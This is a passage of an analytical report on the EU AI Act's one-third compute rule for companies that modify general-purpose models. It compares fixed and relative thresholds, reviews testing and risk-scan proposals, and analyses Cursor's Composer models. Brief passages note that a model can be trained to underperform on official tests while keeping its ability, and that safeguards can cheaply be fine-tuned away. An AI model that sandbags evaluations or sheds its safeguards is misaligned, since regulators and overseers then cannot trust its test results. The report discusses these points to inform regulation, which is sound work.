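If the base is not a systemic-risk model, crossing the cutoff brings fairly light duties, limited to the modification. The modifier must add the changes and the new data sources to the technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Someone who releases the modified model free of charge under an open-source licence, with its weights and basic information about its design and use, is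 exempt from the documentation and representative requirements.

If the base model is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. The modifier then takes on the systemic-risk duties as well, and the open-source exemptions no longer apply. The modifier has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will cross the cutoff, which may be before training ends. The April paper specified that the modifier must then assess the whole model's risks again. The final text omits that sentence but has much the same effect, because it treats the modified model as a systemic-risk model in its own right.

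A modifier can contest the classification by presenting evidence, such as benchmark results, that the modified model is less capable than the most advanced models. The duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence, and the modifier can't argue that safeguards have removed the risk.

The same fraction therefore triggers two very different sets of obligations. A modifier who goes from 33% to 34% of base compute takes on some paperwork in one case and a full safety programme in the other. The April proposal had separate thresholds for the two, one a thousand times higher than the other.

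The final guidelines also omit April's cumulative condition, under which a modifier who brought a smaller base model's total compute above 10^25 FLOP would have taken on the systemic-risk duties. For example, if a base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a modification took 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25. The Act would presume systemic risk if one company had done all that training. But the modification is only 22% of the base compute, so the modifier is not a provider under the one-third criterion, and the original developer never reached 10^25. This can happen with any base model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office had included the condition because nobody would otherwise have assessed such a model's systemic risks. The Commission could still step in by designating the model or by finding a significant change despite the low fraction.

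*Key concerns* raised two sound reasons to drop the condition. A small firm could become the provider of a systemic-risk model by making a minor change to a base model just below 10^25, and modifiers might avoid small safety improvements to stay under the threshold. However, the final rule exempts some large modifications as well as small ones.

### The original developer's own training

The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. The Commission considers the large pre-training run the start of a model's lifecycle, and it treats anything the original provider does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, as part of the same model. If a developer follows a pre-training run of 10^24 FLOP with another 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it still has one model, but an outside company that did the reinforcement learning independently would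 be the provider of a new one. In April the AI Office had planned to apply the same fixed thresholds to original providers and outside companies.

The difference is smaller than it looks because the original provider keeps its existing duties. It must update its documentation and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing risks for as long as the model exists. It must also track the model's total compute and notify the Commission if later training takes that total past 10^25 FLOP.

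The exemption has more effect on deadlines. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that they keep this deadline even if they modify those models. A developer can therefore heavily retrain its own 2024 model in 2026 and still have until August 2027, while an outsider who does the same work and crosses the cutoff gets no grace period.

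It is not always clear who counts as an outsider. Many companies fine-tune a closed model through its developer's online service and never hold the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually and names control over the weights as an important factor, so much commercial fine-tuning may count as the developer's own.

### Responsibility below the cutoff

The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for modifications that use less than a third of the base model's compute, which are the great majority. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But modifiers have no legal duty to tell the provider what they did. Orrick suggests that providers add such a duty to their contracts, along with audit rights, limits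 on permitted fine-tuning and compensation for any fines.

That can work when a provider licenses a model to a known customer. The provider of an open model has no such relationship with the people who download it, and many of these terms could disqualify it from the open-source exemptions, which require that anyone be free to modify the model. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions on use, but a right to be told about every fine-tune goes well beyond those.

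Orrick also found no rule on whether one modifier's successive changes count together toward the threshold. Suppose a company modifies a model using 20% of the base model's compute in March and another 20% in September. The total exceeds one third, though neither run does alone. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running count because the Act generally applies to a model over its whole life, but the guidelines do not require one.

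### Responses to the consultation

The companies and associations that replied in May 2025 were responding to the AI Office's fixed thresholds, so their views bear on the fraction only indirectly. The survey asked whether training compute was the best available measure of how much someone had modified a model. AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, answered yes in its *Consultation Response* (2025), although it answered no when asked whether compute was the best available measure of a model's general capabilities. It still wanted to exempt fine-tuning unless the changes significantly widened the range of tasks a model could do or the kinds of input and output it could handle. Its members mostly adapt models for narrow work such as credit assessment, which they regard as ordinary use.

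BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies, objected more strongly, calling the compute threshold "arbitrary". It wanted modifiers to become providers only if they significantly increased a model's core capabilities and risks, and gave the example of a company that adjusts a model to filter emails. *Key concerns* took a position between the two. It accepted compute for the time being but preferred to test capabilities directly, and asked for such a test as an optional alternative.

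None of the three respondents asked for a threshold based on a fraction of the base model's compute, and two warned that modifiers often can't find out what that compute was. The Commission adopted one anyway, with the fallback for cases where the figure is unknown. The higher cutoff still gave these respondents much of what they wanted. Building an email filter takes far less than a third of a large model's training compute, so BSA's example is exempt without any test of capabilities.

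### Enforcement and the 10^25 figure

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is therefore €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to an earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team of that size could not review thousands of fine-tunes, so a cutoff that few modifiers reach suits it.

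No action against a modifier seems to have become public, and the Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third rule. It has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it.

The Act's own figure of 10^25 FLOP is more actively disputed. France and Germany pushed in 2025 to raise it and ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher and leading voice for caution, and other experts also supported a revision. *Key concerns* called for 10^26 FLOP. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

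In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

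One advantage of a fraction is that regulators can update the main threshold without changing the cutoff for modifiers who know the base model's compute. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff for modifying a base model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would stay at 10^25 FLOP. Only the consequences of crossing it would change, because the base model would no longer be presumed to carry systemic risk and the modifier would owe documentation instead of a full risk assessment.

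If a modifier of the same base model can't establish how much compute was used to train it, a fallback cutoff applies, which is now a third of 10^25 FLOP. Once the model left the systemic-risk class, that cutoff would fall to a third of 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times lower. Unless the Commission also changed the fallback, a reform meant to lighten the rules would bring some modifiers under them for the first time.

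## The case for judging the change itself

The European Commission treats compute as only an indication that a model has changed significantly. A modification can change a model a great deal with little compute, or change it little with a lot. Some researchers would therefore judge the change itself, by testing the model or reviewing the risks the modification creates. Most of them would keep a compute threshold for some purpose, but none would rely on it alone.

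### Testing the base model for what others might do with it

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, but they still want regulators to allow for later changes to a model. A regulator would set the threshold based on finished products. If ChatGPT seems to need oversight, the threshold should be low enough to catch GPT-4, the model behind it, even if the pre-trained version alone would have caused no concern. The regulator could then lower the threshold by another factor of ten or so in case post-training methods improve. The developer of a model above the threshold would test it with fine-tuning and other enhancements applied, to find out how capable it can become. Minor variants would need no new tests, but Heim and Koessler suggest retesting enhanced versions periodically and whenever they amount to a new model family.

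Under this plan, a modifier's own compute would not trigger any requirements. One developer's tests would cover thousands of fine-tunes, making this by far the cheapest arrangement. But it works only if the developer can roughly foresee what modifiers will achieve. Heim and Koessler had some grounds for thinking so in 2024. They expected post-training to improve models step by step, without letting a model "leapfrog" others that had orders of magnitude more pre-training. Some enhancements also work better on larger models, which would help preserve the ranking of models by pre-training compute.

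This advice has become less practical as post-training has grown. When fine-tuning took 1% of pre-training compute, a developer could imitate a modifier's work with that much extra compute. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg's study of the AI Act and European liability law, cites an estimate that post-training may have taken 40% of all the compute for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which would be two thirds as much as pre-training took. A developer who wanted to know in advance what another company could do with a run of that size would need the same amount of extra compute. The advice still suits small fine-tunes, which are the great majority, but it suits large reinforcement learning runs much less well. Those runs are probably the modifications most likely to add abilities that the original developer never tested for.

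### A compute threshold plus a review of risks

Hacker and Holweg propose "compute and consequence scanning", which keeps the one-third cutoff but adds a second way to become a provider. The compute check comes first, and anyone above the cutoff becomes a provider unless they can produce extensive evidence that the model's risks have not materially changed. Modifiers below it must still carry out a consequence scan, which means identifying the people the modified model could affect and asking what new harm it could do them or what existing harm it makes more likely. A major new or increased risk makes the modifier a provider, however little compute they used. A risk such as discrimination brings the basic duties that apply to any general-purpose model, while a systemic risk brings the safety duties as well.

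The scan is a form of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product can fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect.

Suppose two companies each fine-tune the same 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which is far below the one-third cutoff. One company uses well-curated data about industrial machinery. Its scan finds no major new risk, so it has no duties. The other company's data include many news reports of criminal accusations within one organisation, and the modified model starts to accuse an innocent member of that organisation. Hacker and Holweg think a scan would have revealed this danger from the data alone, so the second company is a provider with at least the basic duties. They leave open whether such false statements could ever be a systemic risk.

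Some methods are treated more strictly regardless of the data used. A company that uses reinforcement learning on human or AI feedback counts as a provider unless it can show that the model's risks stayed stable. Anyone who disables safeguards by changing the weights normally counts as one too. Distillation produces an entirely new model. The scan also covers changes that don't alter the weights. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally trigger nothing, but connecting it to a nuclear oversight agency's files might.

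Hacker and Holweg considered two simpler rules. One would treat every fine-tune as significant until tests showed otherwise, which they thought too heavy a burden for most modifiers. The other would use a compute threshold alone, which misses dangerous changes that use little compute. In their view, a cutoff as high as one third is defensible only if combined with a scan. They propose that someone who makes a substantial modification should do a proportionate risk evaluation instead of taking on a provider's full duties, and that someone who makes a minor one should do an internal review and some documentation. Small firms could work from templates and codes of conduct but would remain fully liable for harm.

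Hacker and Holweg derive this test, which is not in the AI Act, by analogy from the Act's rules on modifying high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in recruitment. They accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether the analogy holds. But the Commission could apply a similar test without new legislation, because its guidelines already allow that a change below the one-third compute threshold can count as significant.

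A bigger difficulty is that a scan relies on predicting harm. Hacker and Holweg justify it partly by pointing out that even a small fine-tune can make a model misbehave in ways nobody expected. But a company will not foresee those effects by reading through its harmless-looking data and asking whom the model might hurt. A scan should catch a plan to train on hate speech, but finding unexpected effects requires testing the modified model. Hacker and Holweg do recommend running the same tests on the original and modified versions and comparing the results.

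### Measuring how far a model has moved

For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, worked out how such a comparison could produce a number. They start from a capability profile, a short list of scores for broad cognitive abilities. Each score reflects how difficult tasks can get before the model begins to fail them. The tester draws up one profile for the base model and another for the modified model, takes the difference between the two scores for each ability, ignores whether it is a gain or a loss, and adds up the differences:

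d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

Here b₁ to bₙ are the base model's scores and a₁ to aₙ are the modified model's. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose using four abilities. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| After one modification | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| After a further modification | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

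The first modification moves the model by 0 + 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8. The second moves it by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8. The distance between the base model and the final version is 0.4 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6, the sum of the two steps. If the law set the cutoff at 1.0, neither modification would cross it alone, but the two together would.

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure because the steps add up to the total change, as long as later changes do not reverse earlier ones. Other common measures lack this property. If the tester recorded only the largest change in any one ability, the steps would be 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1.0, but the total change would be 0.8. A measure that adds up suits models that several people modify in turn, a case that the European guidelines leave unclear.

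They also considered comparing the models' individual answers. Both models take the same multiple-choice tests, and the tester calculates how often the models choose the same option, correcting for agreement by chance. If two models agree on 80% of questions, and two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree on 60%, the score is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

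The two methods can give opposite results. A modified model may get different questions right but still answer the same share correctly at every level of difficulty, so its answers change but its profile does not. Another may answer every easy and moderate question as before but start to succeed at the next level up, which changes its profile a lot even though few of its answers differ.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of their capabilities. Single answers depend heavily on which tests the regulator picks, and covering everything would take too many tests to be practical. Profiles also predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, and the regulator could reuse tests that would already help it decide whether a model is general-purpose.

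They acknowledge a drawback of that preference, which is that a model that becomes much better at a few specific tasks may keep almost the same profile. If one of those tasks is designing a pathogen, the narrow change matters more than a broad one. A profile of abilities also leaves out what a model is inclined to do. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may leave its abilities unchanged, in which case the distance would be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding scores for such inclinations but leave the details to future work. The measure also counts losses the same as gains, so someone who made a model worse at everything could count as a provider. That might be reasonable for a duty to update documentation, but it is hard to justify for a duty to assess systemic risk.

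### Why they set no compute threshold

Because full testing is laborious, Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked for proxies that are easier to measure, including the money, compute and data used in a modification. A regulator could set a threshold for any of these as a fixed amount or relative to the base model. They concluded that setting such a threshold requires experiments. Training an adapter takes less compute than full fine-tuning, so the same compute may change a model by different amounts depending on the method. Removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Storing the weights at lower precision can change a model's behaviour with hardly any compute.

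Pacchiardi and colleagues also doubt that developers can allow for modifications in advance. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems exempt changes that the provider foresaw and assessed beforehand. A similar exemption for models would require a way to calculate how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. They know of no such technique and do not expect one soon. This counts against Heim and Koessler's plan, which relies on the developer's tests to anticipate what modifiers will do. It also partly undercuts the Commission's assumption that original providers can foresee the effects of modifications below the one-third threshold.

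The experiments they propose would study one modification method at a time, such as supervised fine-tuning with adapters:

1. Choose the quantities that describe the modification, such as compute or number of examples.
2. Plan a series of experiments that vary those quantities systematically.
3. Carry out the modifications on several base models.
4. Measure the distance between each model's profile before and after.
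5. If one of the quantities, or a combination, predicts the distance well enough, set its threshold at the value that corresponds to the chosen distance.

In their worked example, a researcher would store GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, three older and fairly small language models, at precisions of 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and check whether the number of bits predicts how much the profile changes. They think regulators could focus on a few popular methods, since those produce most modified models.

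Experiments like these could do much to settle the dispute between fixed and relative thresholds. A researcher would vary modification compute M and base compute B separately. If modifications with the same ratio M/B moved profiles by about the same distance on small and large base models, a relative threshold would be the better stand-in. If the distance depended on M regardless of the base model, a fixed threshold would be better. The answer might well differ between methods, or neither M/B nor M might predict the distance well. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the experiments but report no results, so their study doesn't support one third or any other number. Even with good data, someone would have to decide how large a distance makes a new model, which Pacchiardi and colleagues regard as a choice for policymakers.

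### Comparing the possible triggers

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare more than a dozen possible triggers for regulating a modifier. They want a trigger that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and does not apply to too many people. None of the triggers meets all four conditions. The table gives their assessment of six of them.

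| Trigger | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's revenue or staff | Easy to measure | Says little about risk |
| Compute used, as an amount or a share of base compute | Easy to measure, and mostly catches well-resourced actors | Misses cheap removal of safeguards, and a modifier can stop just below it |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | More precise than the type of modification | Misses small but harmful datasets |
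| Type of data, such as weapons-related material | Targets particular dangers | Hard to separate from ordinary biology or chemistry |
| Changes to safety features | Tracks some risks fairly well | Ignores how large the change is |
| Gain in capability | Probably tracks some risks well | Requires testing, and only after the modification |

Williams and colleagues group fixed and relative compute thresholds together and list the same advantages and drawbacks for both. They think the choice between the two matters less than what both miss.

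Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance, and with duties on original developers to consider how others might modify their models, rather than regulating modifiers straight away. One possible duty would require a developer to block fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the base model's training compute, or to run further checks before allowing it. That could work for a company that offers fine-tuning through its own online service, but Williams and colleagues admit that many such duties would be impractical for open models. Meanwhile, regulators would track harms and investigate whether modified models caused them.

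In case that proves insufficient, they sketch a filter for deciding which modifiers should have duties. It applies only if the base model is already regulated. It covers modifiers who knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards, or who had other reasons to believe that the modification created an unacceptable risk. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks in dangerous fields or the use of a substantial amount of compute. Anyone covered would have to register and show either that the risk remains acceptable or that they have reduced it.

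Compute is thus one warning sign among several. Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a high cutoff, for example 10% of the threshold for regulating base models. The EU's threshold for systemic-risk models is 10^25 FLOP, so the cutoff would be 10^24 FLOP. This cutoff would be fixed, and it would be less than a third of the lowest cutoff that the one-third rule can give for those models.

The filter makes sense for deliberate removal of safeguards, which takes little compute and the modifier can hardly deny knowing about. It works less well for accidental damage, because a modifier who never tests the model may have no reason to believe anything is wrong. A rule based on knowledge gives careless modifiers an advantage over careful ones unless it also covers what they should have known. The filter also exempts every modification of an unregulated base model, even though Williams and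 colleagues acknowledge that someone could in theory improve a weaker model enough to make it dangerous.

### What testing costs the modifier

The main objection to all these proposals is that they are hard to carry out. For a hobbyist whose fine-tune takes eleven hours on one rented chip, a thorough evaluation would cost far more than the training. A comparison also requires results for the base model, so the modifier has to test both models unless the base model's developer publishes usable results. Heim and Koessler add that slightly rewording a question can change a model's answers, that researchers disagree about what an adequate evaluation is, and that it is especially hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. An outside inspector may also have to repeat the tests to check the results.

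Developers can also manipulate test results by picking favourable tests or by training a model to do badly on the official ones while it keeps the underlying ability. A modifier who wanted to avoid duties under a distance rule would aim to keep scores unchanged. A regulator could respond by keeping the tests secret or changing them often, but modifiers would then find it even harder to tell whether the duties applied to them.

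Tests can't trigger a duty that has to begin before training, such as protecting the weights from theft during the run, because there is no modified model to test yet. A company can do Hacker and Holweg's scan before training, by reviewing its planned data and intended uses. The scan gives a less certain answer than a test, though, since two honest companies could review the same plan and disagree about whether a risk was "major".

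That uncertainty is already expensive under the existing rules. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes two companies that struggled to work out their legal role. One sells a platform of chatbots built on GPT-4 and had changed only the prompts and the documents the model could consult. It was unsure whether using its own brand name made it a provider, so it took advice from a compliance firm and decided to keep extra documentation as a precaution. The other, the Swiss company Unique AI, builds AI agents for banks and insurers and obtained a legal opinion from a law firm. Neither had altered any weights, so neither had modified a model in the sense that the compute threshold addresses. A co-author works for the compliance firm in the first case and has a commercial interest in such questions, but the examples are believable. If companies that changed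 no weights needed advice on their legal role, a test based on "major" risks would also send many who do modify models to lawyers.

Endal and colleagues describe two approaches. A cautious company documents every adaptation as though the duties applied. A more pragmatic one assumes that they apply only if an adaptation crosses the compute threshold or has clearly changed the model's behaviour, generality or risks, and prepares to defend that view. The cautious approach adds little burden for small modifications of ordinary models, but far more if the base model is a systemic-risk model.

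In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) propose relying less on sorting people into roles. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. They expect fine-tuning, distillation and small specialised models to make compute a poor guide to risk, and they ask the AI Office to reconsider its thresholds. They also propose that, after a model's release, everyone involved share the information others need to deal with harmful incidents. The Act does not currently require providers of ordinary general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Such a reporting duty could cover a modifier without anyone measuring how much the model had changed, although it would help only after something had gone wrong.

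## Which modifiers each rule catches

Tests and risk reviews are slow and expensive, so lawmakers have mostly chosen compute thresholds instead. The choice between a fixed and a relative threshold is largely about fairness between people who modify small models and people who modify large ones. People may disagree about what is fair, but they can calculate which modifiers each rule would burden.

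The table below applies four rules to four invented modifications. The rules are the European Commission's one-third fraction, SB 1047's fixed cutoff of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the higher of the two fixed cutoffs that the EU AI Office proposed in April 2025 (about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP), and the AI Act's cumulative threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The table leaves out side conditions, such as SB 1047's requirement that the base model itself be covered.

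The costs are rough and cover only computing. In its annex on measuring compute, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.78 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 10^24 FLOP cost about $1.1 million and 10^26 FLOP cost about $112 million, which is close to the higher of Jack Clark's 2024 estimates. The $2 is a round assumption, and at $3 every cost would be 50% higher.

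| Base compute | Modification compute | Share of base | Rough cost | Over one third | Over 3 × 10^25 | Over 3.3 × 10^24 | Total over 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 | 50% | $56,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 20% | $112 million | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10^25 | 10^22 | 0.1% | $11,000 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 10^25 | 10^25 | 100% | $11 million | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

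The one-third rule exempts a company that spends $112 million but imposes duties on one that spends $56,000. The exempt run is 2,000 times as large as the other, and ten times the size at which EU law presumes that a model trained from scratch poses systemic risk. The base model's developer would presumably remain responsible for the result, although it neither planned nor carried out the run.

Only the cumulative rule catches the $11,000 run. Its base model was trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP and the rule applies above that figure, so any further training exceeds the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. That would exempt both runs on this base model, but anyone who modified a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would face the same problem.

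### Where the two designs agree

A fixed cutoff A equals a relative cutoff f × B when the base model's training compute, B, is A / f. The relative cutoff is stricter for base models below that value and looser for those above it. If f is one third, a fixed cutoff of 3 × 10^25 FLOP equals the relative cutoff for a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a fixed cutoff of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP equals it for one trained with about 10^25 FLOP.

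The two cutoffs can be far apart when the base model is well above or below the crossing point. For a base model trained with 10^23 FLOP, the relative cutoff is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a fixed cutoff of 3 × 10^25 is 900 times higher. Modifications that cost between about $37,000 and $34 million would trigger duties only under the relative rule. For a base model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, modifications that cost between about $34 million and $187 million would trigger duties only under the fixed rule. Small base models are far more common than huge ones, so most of the modifications on which the rules disagree would be fairly cheap, but the few expensive ones would involve some of the most capable models.

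The AI Office's higher cutoff was a third of 10^25 FLOP, so it equals the one-third rule's cutoff for a base model trained with 10^25 FLOP, where the presumption of systemic risk begins. For every larger base model, the Commission's switch from a fixed to a relative threshold made the rule more lenient. For a base model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff rose fiftyfold, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

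Under a cumulative threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a modifier can add 10^25 − B FLOP before reaching the threshold, where B is the base model's training compute. This allowance shrinks as B grows, whereas the one-third rule's allowance increases. Both rules allow 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP when B is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The one-third rule is stricter for base models below that size, and the cumulative rule is stricter above it.

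Changing A or f moves these crossing points but does not remove them. Lawmakers need a cutoff that rises with the size of the base model if they want to treat alike all modifiers who train on the same amount of new data, and a fixed cutoff if they want to treat alike all who use the same amount of compute.

### The burden on small modifiers

The Commission argues that modifying a small model is cheap because the model is small, even if the modification is extensive. By that reasoning, the $56,000 run belongs under the one-third rule, even though it looks like a hobby project. Suppose its base model has a billion parameters. The base model's 10^23 FLOP then correspond to about 17 trillion tokens of training, and the modifier added another 8 trillion. The same work on a model with 405 billion parameters would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $23 million, which few people would call a minor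 modification.

A relative threshold is a good measure of how much the modifier did, but it doesn't account for what they can afford. Suppose the paperwork costs every modifier $20,000. If the base model took 10^23 FLOP to train, duties begin at about $37,000 of computing, and the paperwork adds more than half to that cost. If the base model took 10^25 FLOP, duties begin at about $3.7 million, and the paperwork adds roughly 0.5%.

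For small models, the European duties are light and cover only the modification. The heavy duties apply to someone who crosses the one-third cutoff on a systemic-risk model, which normally takes a run of more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. They may also apply when the base model is below 10^25 FLOP but the modification brings the total above it. The guidelines' passage on modifiers doesn't cover that case, but in the annex the European Commission tells providers to count the compute used to produce any existing weights they started from.

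On that reading, the smallest run that could trigger the heavy duties is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, on a base model trained with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and would cost about $2.8 million. A $56,000 run will not require anyone to take on a full safety programme unless the Commission designates a smaller model as a systemic risk.

There is therefore little reason to call the European rule harsh. That criticism would be much stronger against a one-third rule with SB 1047's duties, because a modifier could need yearly outside audits after spending $37,000 on computing. A relative threshold is fair to small modifiers only if the duties also grow with the base model.

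Lighter duties do not address the opposite problem of leniency towards large modifiers. A compute threshold is supposed to track spending, but under the one-third rule, a company modifying a base model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP can spend up to $187 million on computing without becoming a provider.

The Commission assumes that original providers can foresee the effects of modifications below one third, which is also hard to accept at this scale. The provider of this base model would have to anticipate what another company could do with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. No model had taken that much to train by January 2025, when Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put 10^26 operations at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models.

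For now this problem is mostly theoretical, because few outsiders can get the weights of a model that large. But outside companies are already making very large modifications to models at the next scale down.

### Cursor's Composer models

The clearest case is Composer 2, released in March 2026 by Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor. The model works through software tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It continued pre-training on a large collection of data, mostly code, and then updated all the weights using reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Moonshot confirmed the model's origin in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and described Cursor's access as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

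Cursor employee Lee Robinson wrote on 20 March that only about a quarter of "the compute spent on the final model" came from the base. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, quotes the post and calls the ratio the first public figure of its kind for a product built on an open model. But The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) paraphrases Robinson as saying that a quarter of the pre-training came from the base.

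If a quarter of the total came from the base, Cursor used three times the base compute, which is nine times the European cutoff of one third. In The Decoder's version, the ratio would be at least similar, because Cursor would have done three quarters of the pre-training and then added its reinforcement learning. A regulator would have to exclude more than eight ninths of Cursor's compute to bring it below the cutoff, so the conclusion holds even if people dispute what to count. They might dispute, for example, the large part of reinforcement learning compute that goes into generating answers for the scoring procedure to rate.

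The other rules depend on absolute amounts of compute, which outsiders have to estimate. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token, so training it on a trillion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the most heavily trained models in the Commission's annex on 36 trillion. The table below assumes that Moonshot used between 15 and 36 trillion tokens.

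It also includes Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the model starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85%.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base compute (FLOP) | 2.9 to 6.9 × 10^24 | 2.9 to 6.9 × 10^24 |
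| Modification compute (FLOP) | 0.9 to 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 to 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Share of base | 300% | 570% |
| Over one third | Yes | Yes |
| Over 3 × 10^25 | No | Possibly |
| Over 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Total over 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

The answers for Composer 2 don't depend much on the estimate. Its total would exceed 3 × 10^25 FLOP only if Moonshot had used more than 52 trillion tokens, and would stay below 10^25 only if Moonshot had used fewer than 13 trillion. The answer for Composer 2.5 is less certain, because its total exceeds 3 × 10^25 if Moonshot used more than about 28 trillion. Cursor wouldn't face this uncertainty under a fixed rule, because it knows how much compute it used.

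At $2 an hour for an H100, Composer 2's modification would have cost $10 million to $23 million. Cursor probably paid less per operation, because it trained with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which newer chips process faster. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

This case is a strong argument against a fixed cutoff as high as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Cursor did about three quarters of the training, yet the rule would leave Moonshot responsible for the result. The model's performance also changed considerably, at least at programming tasks. On Cursor's own test, built from its engineers' coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, close to the 63.9 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

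Scores rose less on public tests. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks to complete through a computer's command line, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of reported problems in public software projects, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor tested it, but 73.0 according to Moonshot. These tests provide little evidence about abilities outside software.

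If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is probably a provider under the one-third criterion. It would then have to publish a summary of its added training data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists that data as undisclosed for Composer 2.5. If the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 counts towards Composer 2's total, the law would presume that Composer 2 is a systemic-risk model, even though Kimi K2.5 was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Cursor could contest that presumption with evidence that a model specialised in coding lacks the broad capabilities of the most advanced models.

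Composer 2.5 also shows that base compute is ambiguous when a model has several ancestors. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5 Review* (2026) reads Cursor's chart as attributing 7.5% of the compute to Kimi K2 and another 7.5% to its development into Kimi K2.5. Cursor used 5.7 times the base compute if both stages count as the base, and more than eleven times if only the later one does. The result under the one-third rule is the same either way, but the choice of base would change the result for a modification near the cutoff.

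Cursor's preparations give a small example of the Commission's point about equal treatment. The company tried its continued pre-training method on a Qwen model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, roughly a tenth as many as Kimi K2.5, so training on the same tokens would take about a tenth of the compute. A fixed cutoff could catch the method on Kimi but miss it on Qwen. A relative cutoff would treat the two alike if the original developers had trained both models on similar amounts of data.

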